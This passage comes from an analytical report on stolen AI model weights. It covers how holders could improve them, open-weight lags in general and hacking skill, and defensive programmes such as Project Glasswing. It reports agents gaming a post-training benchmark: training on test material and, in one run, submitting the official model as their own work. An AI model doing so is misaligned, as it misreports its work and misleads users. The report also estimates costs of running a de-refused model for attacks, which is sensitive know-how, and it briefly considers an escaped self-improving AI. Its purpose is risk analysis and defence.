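These figures are uncertain. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript, and Bloomberg had not verified it either, according to its report in The Business Times, *DeepSeek suspends fundraising after founder’s alleged US-China AI comments go viral*. Liang was speaking to investors, and a chip shortage is a more flattering explanation for trailing American companies than a lack of ideas. He did not explain why he counted four Huawei chips as one of Nvidia's. The shortage may also ease sooner than he suggested. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reports that he expected Huawei to start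 delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026.

DeepSeek has done well with few chips before. OKDIARIO notes that the final training run of its V3 model used 2,048 chips and cost about $5.6 million, though that cost excludes earlier research.

### Whether the model can supply the missing skill

In the transcript, Liang says that talent is not the bottleneck. That is plausible for DeepSeek, but less so for a group with no machine-learning engineers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model. A capable model might do some of the researchers' work, and Rank and colleagues' benchmark, PostTrainBench, measures how well models do one part of it.

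The benchmark gives an AI agent a small raw model, a target test, one H100, internet access and ten hours. The agent gets no starter code, training data or human help, so it has to find or write the data, choose a method, run the training and submit a finished model. The four raw models have between 1.7 and 4 billion weights, and the seven tests cover maths, science, programming, tool use, creative writing and health advice. The human comparison is the official version of each model, which its developer post-trained.

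In the March 2026 paper, Rank and colleagues reported that the best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored an average of 23.2%. The raw models averaged 7.5% and the official versions 51.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored only 9.9%.

Much of the early improvement was easy to get because raw models often give the right answer in the wrong format. Showing them a few solved examples raised their average to 18.1% without any training. Rank and colleagues therefore expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily and to find it much harder to match the official versions.

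Agents have since passed 30%. In Moonshot's November results for version 1.2 of the benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 44.6, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 43.8 and GPT-6 Astra scored 41.9. K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in the comparison, scored 36.5. Moonshot's table has no score for the official versions, and the benchmark has changed since March, so these numbers do not show how much of the gap remains.

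*TrainExplorer* (2026), which proposes a new method for such agents, compares versions of one raw model, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. The table shows the official version beside the versions that two existing agents produced.

| Test | Official version | Trained by GPT-5.6 Sol | Trained by Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 26.7 | 15.0 | 18.9 |
| School maths | 82.2 | 75.0 | 76.4 |
| Graduate-level science | 33.3 | 30.5 | 16.1 |
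| Writing short programs | 70.1 | 56.1 | 58.9 |
| Using software tools | 84.0 | 93.5 | 0.0 |
| Creative writing | 49.2 | 13.6 | 28.5 |
| Health advice | 29.6 | 27.5 | 34.9 |
| Weighted average | 44.8 | 36.5 | 30.3 |

The raw model's average was 4.5. Kimi K3, which anyone can download, therefore did much of what Alibaba's engineers had done, and outdid them on health advice, but it failed completely at teaching the model to use tools. The agents had one advantage in this comparison, because they trained a separate model for each test, while Alibaba's single official version has to do everything reasonably well.

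A bigger limitation is the size of the models. K3.1 Pro has 700 times as many weights as the largest model in the benchmark, and training it requires coordinating hundreds of chips, which no agent on PostTrainBench has to do. The agents in the March study also relied almost entirely on fine-tuning with examples. Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning, and only as a second stage. When agents were given 20 hours instead of ten, they often stopped well before the tenth hour.

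Claude Opus 4.6 was flagged for training on test material in 12 of its 84 runs, and in one run Kimi K2.5 gave up and submitted the official model as its own work. An unskilled user would have trouble spotting such cheating, because the agent would report an excellent score for a model that had memorised the test.

Developers can also train models to be better at post-training. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a way to generate many post-training tasks and train a base model on records of agents' attempts at them. It also lists several scaffolds that have raised scores on PostTrainBench. If these methods carry over to larger models, people without engineers will be able to do more with the weights they have, though they will still need the chips.

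Data may be harder to replace. In the March study, agents mostly used public datasets, which exist for school maths and programming but not for every subject. Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge's view that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data. They think AI systems could help design reinforcement learning tasks, although developers are only beginning to learn how to build good ones. Even then, this training would not cover most laboratory work, because a computer cannot score it.

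### Whether the improvements would feed on themselves

A holder of stolen weights could use the model to do AI research, use the results to build a better model, and repeat. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, ask when such a loop would keep accelerating with no growth in staff or computing. That is roughly the position of a thief with a fixed number of chips. In simplified notation, their condition is

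*a* × *b* × *c* > 1

Here *a* is the return to research: the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so *a* is about 1. *b* is the number of points a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, when its training becomes about 2.7 times as efficient. Its value is about 6.5. *c* is the proportional increase in research effort from each extra point. The loop sustains itself if *c* is above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15% per point.

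The estimate of *c* comes from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points on the index since early 2025, when the productivity benefit was close to zero. That gives ln 4 ÷ 16, or about 9% per point. The product of the three terms is then about 0.56, well below the level at which the loop would sustain itself.

The economists themselves call this a rough calculation. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop even weaker, but they also think the gain per point is rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running models for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. With a product below 1, improvement continues but slows unless someone adds more people or chips.

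The estimate is for leading companies. A thief would probably do worse, because even good ideas from a model can't be tested without enough computing power. Cunningham and colleagues also cite evidence that training methods have improved about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If many new methods work well only with a lot of computing power, someone with few chips gains little from inventing or copying them. An AI system that escaped its developer's control and tried to improve itself would face the same limits.

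### A criminal group, a company and a state

A criminal group could probably get most of what it wants from the cheap gains. For about $52,000, it could rent 24 H100s for a month and run a compressed K3.1 Pro with its refusals removed, using published scaffolds and giving the model plenty of running time on a few targets. Judging by the PostTrainBench results, an AI agent could also fine-tune a small model for a narrow task with a clear score. The group could not expect much improvement in work that a computer cannot score. It also has no realistic way of raising the model's general ability, so it would have to wait for somebody to publish a better model.

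A mid-sized company could rent 560 H100s for a month for about $1.2 million and train all of a model's weights. With its own engineers and records, it could make the model much better at its own kind of work, unless the original developer had already trained it heavily for that, as OpenAI had with gpt-oss before its hacking experiment. A broad improvement like K3.1 Pro's would need many more tasks and more computing, and the company could not run the experiments needed to develop a new base model. It also has little reason to use stolen weights, since it can legally download open ones and switch when a better base model appears.

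A state with large clusters could do all of this, run thousands of sessions, and train the model on classified data that its developer never had. It could also set the model to work on AI research. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, warn that China's ample energy and willingness to build could tip the balance of technological power in its favour if it stole a system able to automate research.

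Liang's figures count against this, at least for now, because China is short of chips. Transformer reports that OpenAI planned to run its automated research "intern" on about eight times as much effective computing as DeepSeek had in total, so DeepSeek could not have run a stolen copy on that scale. But a government could pool chips from many companies. Liang wanted 200,000 chips, little more than a quarter of the 750,000 that Huawei expected to make in 2026.

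A state would also need to keep up with the developer's newer models. Delaney and Acharya point out that companies use their best models internally for months before release, so a thief who wants to reach the frontier has to steal those. The state would also have to keep stealing new models unless it could build the next one itself.

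## How long a lead over open-weight models lasts

A stolen model gives its holder an advantage over the public only until someone releases an open-weight model that is as good. The lag between closed and open-weight models therefore limits how much preparation time better security can provide.

### Matching scores and subtracting dates

To measure a lag, researchers give open-weight and closed models the same test. They take an open-weight model that came out on date *D*, find the earliest date *T* on which a closed model had scored at least as well, and subtract:

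lag = *D* − *T*

In June 2026, yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* applied this rule to Artificial Analysis' index. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai) had just published, scored 51. The lag was 3.4 months, the time since OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already scored 60.

An open-weight model could take longer than 3.4 months to reach 60. Nobody can measure a lag until an open-weight model has caught up, so the average leaves out abilities that open models still lack. If closed models have just made an unusually large jump, past lags may be a poor guide to how long others will take to follow.

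### Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023 (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3 months), as measured by its Epoch Capabilities Index. For January to late May 2026, it found an average lag of four months and 8 index points. These estimates are weak evidence that the lag grew, because four months is well within the earlier interval and Epoch AI had also changed its procedure.

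The lead varies widely around these averages. According to Epoch, DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, however, was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

For the 2026 estimate, Epoch took the best open-weight model available on each day, found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better, and counted the days since. To allow for error in the scores, it recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. Epoch counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose from four months to six.

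Kimi K2.6 shows why the rule makes such a difference. Released in April 2026, it scored 151.6 in Epoch's table, above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). By these best estimates, K2.6 was at least five months behind when it came out. But its plausible range, 148.4 to 159.3, overlaps heavily with Gemini 3 Pro's, 150.8 to 161.4. K2.6 could therefore easily count as level with Gemini 3 Pro under the 5% rule, which would shorten its lag.

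Epoch also counts from the last day on which the leading closed model was level with the open model, whereas the simple rule counts from the first. Suppose a closed model leads from January until a better one replaces it in June, and an open model matches the January model in September. The lag is eight months by the simple rule and three by Epoch's. Eight is closer to the preparation time, because defenders could have used the January model as soon as it was released. Epoch's daily averaging has the opposite effect and lengthens its estimate, because the lag grows until the next open model arrives.

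Epoch's 2026 figures for the gap in points and the gap in months also don't match well. In its table, the best closed-model score rose from 150.0 in August 2025 to 159.4 in April 2026, or about 1.1 points a month. At that pace, an 8-point gap equals about seven months of progress, which is closer to the stricter estimate of six months than to the headline figure of four.

Epoch gives two more reasons why its figure may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. Leading companies also keep some of their most capable models unreleased, and the index excludes these. The second reason matters less for preparation time, because a model that sits unused inside one company does not help outside defenders prepare.

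All these figures are for the best open-weight models, most of which need rented data-centre chips. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page summarises an August 2025 finding that smaller models, which fit on a consumer graphics card, matched the frontier within a year. Someone who insists on running a model at home, which leaves no rental record with a cloud company, may therefore have to wait several months longer than someone willing to rent.

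### How the choice of test changes the answer

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is AISI's American counterpart. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model level with GPT-5.2 in overall ability. GPT-5.2 came out six months earlier. GLM-5.2 is the model that trailed by 3.4 months on the Artificial Analysis index.

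CAISI estimated ability with a method that psychologists developed for scoring exams. It assumes that a model's chance of answering a question correctly is

1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

where *θ* is the model's ability and *δ* is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance is 50%. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, in this case from 35 models and 15 benchmarks. Because the method allows for the difficulty of each question, CAISI could compare models that had not all taken the same tests.

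CAISI's results also show how much a public test can overstate an open model's relative ability. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0. Zhipu had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on programming, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Training on test material may explain part of the difference between the two tests. But PortBench also tests a different skill and leaves more room for the best models to score higher, so the difference does not prove that Zhipu trained on the public problems.

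A model can do better on a test because it has already seen the material, even if nobody intended that. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular on GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, which Zhipu published in August. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed code from memory, which gave it an early clue or supported a finding it had already made. Cutting off internet access does not prevent this. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so memory can raise the scores of both open and closed models, and it distorts the measured lag between them only if one group benefits more.

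Poor testing conditions bias the result in the opposite direction, because they make an open model look weaker than it is and therefore further behind. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics without the prompt that Zhipu recommends. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

Some skills have also spread more slowly than the averages suggest. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that no open-weight model had matched o1 on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, about eleven months after OpenAI first released an o1 model in September 2024. Yet on Epoch's index at the time, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 139.6, just below o1's 140.6. In September 2026, Epoch AI found that open models trailed by about seven months on a test of visual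 reasoning about assembling IKEA furniture.

### The lag in hacking skills

A general index combines many skills that have little to do with misuse. The time available to prepare depends more on the lag in dangerous skills, and of these, hacking has the most measurements.

AISI's July 2026 estimate of four to seven months came from two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. A technically trained person with little security experience could do 18 of them, while 25 needed one to three years in the field, 19 needed three to ten, and 8 needed an expert. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months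 older. AISI found the same matches when it used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens per task.

The second kind of test was the cyber range, a simulated network in which the model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. AISI's main example has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. It got as far as the earlier Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability even when it was new.

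AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has only a few and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task. The ranges also lack defenders who respond to attacks. In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months, so on this measure it had narrowed.

The open-weight models were also much cheaper to run. AISI compared costs at the developers' advertised prices, using only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

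| Comparison | Older closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One task, Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| One task, Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 |
| One full run on the range, Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | about $85 | $46 |
| One full run on the range, Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | about $85 | $1.19 |

For the price of one task with Opus 4.5, an attacker could make about 45 attempts with V4-Pro, but the extra attempts may not help V4-Pro complete a long attack if it always stalls at the same step. AISI ran the open models on other companies' machines, so its actual costs may have differed from these figures.

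### Kimi K3 and later models

AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench before Moonshot had published the model's weights. Their results appeared on 23 July, eight days after the model's launch, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model must turn each flaw into an attack and earns credit for each stage it completes, from crashing the program to making it run code of the attacker's choice.

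*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2%, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, and the leading American models, which the institutes did not name, averaged 76.2%. The American models reached the final stage on 20 of the 41 flaws, and K3 reached it on none.

A gap of 44 points does not translate directly into months of lead. In CAISI's earlier run of ExploitBench, two models from April, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, scored 40.7 and 57.2. If those scores are comparable with K3's, K3 was below GPT-5.5 and so at least three months behind. The scores are only roughly comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 in the earlier run. In the autumn, K3.1 Pro scored 74.7, close to the American average of July. Testing conditions may have differed there too, but a large gap in points can apparently close within a few months.

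In July, AISI said its figures could not predict whether open-weight models would catch up with the jump that closed models made in April. GLM-5.3 provides a better test. Anthropic later ran ExploitBench on GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that chance could easily produce. On this measure, an open-weight model had matched the April jump in about four months. Anthropic sells closed models and was arguing that GLM-5.3 was dangerous, so independent estimates deserve more weight.

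Two estimates of the lead appear to disagree. NIST estimated that GLM-5.3 lagged leading American systems by around four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag using a version of Epoch's index for hacking skills. Part of the difference may come from the date each lag is counted from. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe Barry's finding as a match with the top closed models of six to seven months before October, which would be March or April. The same match gives a lag of only four to five months if counted from GLM-5.3's release in August.

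GLM-5.3 did less well on long attacks. Irregular tested it on 13 simulated attacks with many dependent stages, and it completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded so far for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment with somewhat different tests. These results fit AISI's finding that the lag is longer on whole networks than on short tasks.

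A test from November points to a smaller gap. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, relaying a report in WIRED, describes a test by the firm Vals on two simulated company networks. An OpenAI model available only to approved customers achieved about 81% of the objectives, and a DeepSeek model that anyone can download achieved 73%. In the harder network, where the models had to break into one company to reach another, OpenAI's model achieved 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's achieved 21. Each attempt cost $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model and $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's. Two networks are too few for a firm estimate, and the test does not give a lag in months because it compared current models with each other.

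The length of a lag also doesn't measure how dangerous the trailing model is. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

### How a leak could shorten preparation time

These lags describe how long there is to prepare if closed models stay secure. If one leaks, whoever has it can improve it, and it may reach a dangerous level of capability before any open-weight release does. The following example illustrates this with assumed numbers.

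Suppose the best closed model leaks today, and that a capability becomes dangerous *h* = 3 index points above its current level. The closed frontier rises by *r* = 1.25 points a month, slightly faster than in Epoch's table, and open-weight releases follow *L* = 4 months behind. The frontier crosses the dangerous level after

*h*/*r* = 3 ÷ 1.25 = 2.4 months

and open releases cross it after *L* + *h*/*r* = 6.4 months. Without the leak, defenders would have the four months in between to prepare.

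If the leaked model starts *h* points below the level and the people who have it improve it by *q* points a month, it reaches the level after *h*/*q* months. Preparation time ends when either the leaked model or an open release reaches the level.

| Improvement of the leaked model (*q*), points a month | Leaked model crosses after | Preparation time left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12 months | 4 months |
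| 0.5 | 6 months | 3.6 months |
| 0.75 | 4 months | 1.6 months |
| 1 | 3 months | 0.6 months |
| 1.25 | 2.4 months | none |

The leak shortens preparation time only if

*h*/*q* < *L* + *h*/*r*

With these numbers, the leak shortens preparation time only if *q* is above 3 ÷ 6.4, or about 0.47 points a month, because below that rate open releases reach the dangerous level first. Above it, preparation time is very sensitive to *q*. Doubling *q* from 0.5 to 1 takes away three of the remaining 3.6 months.

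The threshold rate of improvement depends on how far the leaked model is from the dangerous level. A model one point away needs to improve by 0.21 points a month, while a model ten points away needs 0.83 because it has to improve for much longer without falling too far behind the frontier. If the model is already at the dangerous level when it leaks, no time is left to prepare for whoever has the copy.

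Defenders lose more preparation time to a leak when open-weight models lag further behind. With a six-month lag, as in Epoch's stricter estimate, defenders have six months to prepare if no model leaks. If a model leaks and improves by 0.5 points a month, they have 3.6 months, a loss of 2.4 months. With a four-month lag, the loss is 0.4 months.

Real improvement would be less regular. A new scaffold might add two points in a week, and then months might pass with no gain. The holder might also improve the model's hacking skills much faster than its general ability, in which case *h*, *q* and *r* should all come from a test of hacking.

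No study appears to have measured *q* on such an index, but Epoch's October 2025 table gives one rough indication of what a developer can achieve. DeepSeek's V3 model scored 132.3 in December 2024, and an updated version scored 136.2 three months later, a gain of about 1.3 points a month. The gain is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. DeepSeek also had the advantages of being the original developer and starting with an early version that had plenty of room to improve. Someone with a leaked copy would probably be slower, but about a third of DeepSeek's pace would be enough to cross the threshold in the example.

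## How the time gained can be turned into safety

A delay in the spread of a dangerous capability helps only if somebody uses the extra time. People outside the AI companies can use it to fix software, stock medical supplies and plan for attacks. The leading developer can use its lead to test its models and work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend) before it trains a more powerful model. If a company keeps a model from the public for six months but trains the successor at full speed, it gives defenders six more months to prepare without giving alignment researchers any extra time.

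### Adapting to a capability that will spread anyway

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) traces the harm from an AI capability through five steps: somebody develops it, it spreads to users, one of them uses it dangerously, that use does initial harm, and the harm leads to wider damage. Most efforts to manage advanced AI act on the first two steps, for instance by training models to refuse requests or limiting who gets access. The paper argues for more work on the last three. It calls this adaptation, which means reducing the damage a capability does while taking its development and spread as given.

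Their running example is a criminal who uses a language model to write convincing personal emails to a company's staff in order to steal secrets. The company can make the attempt harder by hiding its employees' contact details. It can make success less likely by training staff to recognise such emails and letting very few people open sensitive files. It can also limit the damage from a successful theft by planting false documents among the real ones. The expected damage is roughly

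number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

so halving each of the three cuts the total to an eighth, and no single measure has to work perfectly. Adaptation also leaves useful applications alone, whereas blocking a model's answers about viruses hinders students and medical researchers as well as terrorists.

Bernardi and colleagues turned to adaptation because AI gets harder to restrict as it gets cheaper. GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, according to an estimate they cite, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more compute than GPT-3.

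In 2025 the policy researcher Helen Toner used the same trend to argue about timing in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking chips, securing weights and building in safeguards. Toner agrees about the danger. But an attacker needs only a fixed level of capability, such as enough to help a novice hack a power grid, and the cost of reaching any fixed level keeps falling. She writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later.

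She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become more invasive and less effective. Real nuclear controls were also very costly, but the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that they were at least somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium.

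Toner therefore wants governments and companies to use the interval before a capability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer. It begins when people can clearly foresee the capability and ends when it is widely available. AISI's preparation time begins later, when a closed model already has the capability. If people see it coming *F* months before the first closed model has it, and open-weight models follow *L* months after that model, then

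adaptation buffer = *F* + *L*

A lag of four months and a forecast six months ahead would give a buffer of ten months. Better forecasting lengthens the buffer without anyone having to withhold anything. Toner also supports modest efforts to extend the lag, including the existing practice of keeping the newest models closed for a while.

This is a good argument against trying to stop the spread of a capability forever, but it doesn't show that the buffer will be long enough. Toner herself worries that defences may prove too hard to build in time, or that somebody may find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would end the buffer early.

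### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried the idea in practice with Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. The project began with about 50 partners. In June, it added about 150 more in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

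The partners quickly found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave no total for how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed.

Outsiders can follow the fixes only in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The maintainers who look after it are often volunteers. Anthropic scans such software itself and tracks the results on a public dashboard. The table compares the dashboard's latest figures, from Anthropic (2026), with those from May. The May numbers for reports and patches come from Coopersmith (2026), who copied them to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

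| Open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

In the about 23 weeks between these dates, maintainers patched about 23 flaws a week while Anthropic reported about 150 a week. The number of reported but unpatched flaws grew from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear them even if Anthropic reported no more. The true backlog is smaller, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check and some of those will be false alarms.

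A single flaw doesn't take long to fix. Anthropic says a serious one takes two weeks to patch on average, and the industry customarily waits about 45 days after a patch before publishing the details, so that users can install it. The total is about two months, well within a four-month lag. Most of the delay comes from the backlog of flaws. Anthropic reported only 1,862 of the 6,009 flaws that outside security firms had confirmed by November, and it says many are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. Some maintainers also asked it to slow down.

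VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) puts the number of fixes at only 217. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that 217 entries in Anthropic's public ledger have the status "fixed", while maintainers have released patches for 629 reported flaws, whether or not they answered the reports. Neither figure includes repairs by partners such as Microsoft and Cisco to their own products, so both probably understate what the project achieved. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which Cornelißen thinks explains the paper's harsh tone.

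The quality of the reports is also in dispute. The outside firms judged 94% of the findings they checked to be real, but they had checked only a sixth of the total. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings high or critical in severity, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Anthropic now also offers a service that sends unchecked findings to projects that ask for them. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from this service did not describe security flaws.

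In June, Anthropic expected other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. The open-weight GLM-5.3 caught up with Mythos Preview on one hacking benchmark in August. By then, maintainers had patched fewer than 629 of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported, and Anthropic had not yet told them about thousands of others.

Patches are less useful when they come after a capability has spread. Attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes, and with a model like GLM-5.3 they can build an attack before users have installed the update. Anthropic notes that its count of patches doesn't measure how many users have installed them.

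Companies that could repair their own code fixed flaws faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a scanning tool for businesses, customers used it to patch over 2,100 flaws. The tool ran on Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale, so some of the defensive benefit didn't depend on restricted access to Mythos Preview.

### OpenAI's limited release of Astra

OpenAI restricted one group of abilities rather than a whole model. In September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and develop attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI planned to release the model soon but limit its most advanced hacking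 features to a small group of testers. The group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI would not name the companies, so outsiders can't tell how many flaws they found or fixed with Astra.

More is known about GPT-6 Cyber, a later model that OpenAI opened to a limited number of customers in November. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* combines one report from CyberScoop and one from TechCrunch. OpenAI officials said the model had found at least 81 new flaws in Firefox and built attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and CyberScoop reported that the owners had patched them all. TechCrunch described the 948 as "potential issues" for which OpenAI had prepared patches, at a cost of $1.2 million. That is about $1,270 per issue, which is cheap if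 all of them were real flaws, but the cost per real flaw would be higher if many were not.

Restricting a tool to trusted defenders leaves out most defenders. Some security researchers told TechCrunch that OpenAI's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that frontier models had refused many defenders' requests at high rates.

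The companies have tried to widen access for defenders without giving attackers the same tool. In *Daybreak for frontline defenders*, OpenAI promises $1 billion of subsidised access over six months, with priority for water systems, electric grids, local governments and others that cannot afford much security. Anthropic later moved Claude Security to a stronger model, Mythos 5. Customers submit code they own and get back a list of flaws, but cannot use the model directly, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. This suits a company checking its own programs better than one that wants to rehearse an attack on its network.

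### Threats with slower remedies

Software is a favourable case because millions of machines can download a patch the day it is written. Protection against a new disease takes longer because it has to be tested, manufactured and given to people one at a time. In 2020, even with governments in a hurry, about eleven months passed between the publication of the coronavirus's genetic sequence and the first authorisation of a fully tested vaccine. If a model that could help people create new diseases spread after four months, a vaccine programme started on the day the capability appeared would finish far too late.

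Some preparations can be made without knowing which disease is coming. Toner, who stresses that she is no expert in biosecurity, gives examples such as stockpiling protective equipment, watching for outbreaks, building vaccine factories that can expand quickly and checking orders for synthetic DNA, which an attacker might use to build a virus. Governments could start most of these preparations years ahead, so biological defence depends more on early forecasts, the *F* in the formula above, than on a few extra months of secrecy. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had written that its models were close to giving meaningful help.

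### Why time is worth more near dangerous capability

A developer that wants to use its lead to be more cautious has to decide when to do so. One reason to wait until its models are nearly dangerous is that researchers can then study such a model directly, whereas in 2015 people working on AI safety had to guess what advanced systems would look like. They can check whether the model misleads its testers, whether monitoring catches it, and whether a proposed remedy works. The model can also do some of the research. Managers and governments can see the risks more clearly, which may make them more willing to pay for precautions.

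A lead also determines whether the developer can take those precautions without falling behind. Safety researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the extra time and money it takes to make a system safe. Suppose the tax is three months of work. A developer six months ahead of its nearest rival could do that work and still be three months ahead, while a developer with a one-month lead would fall two months behind.

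The relevant lead is over the nearest rival, which may be another closed company. A lag of four to seven months between closed and open-weight models doesn't help a developer whose closed competitor is a few weeks behind. In April 2026, AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability from two models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Better protection of weights would have preserved Anthropic's lead over thieves, but Anthropic had hardly any lead over OpenAI on this measure.

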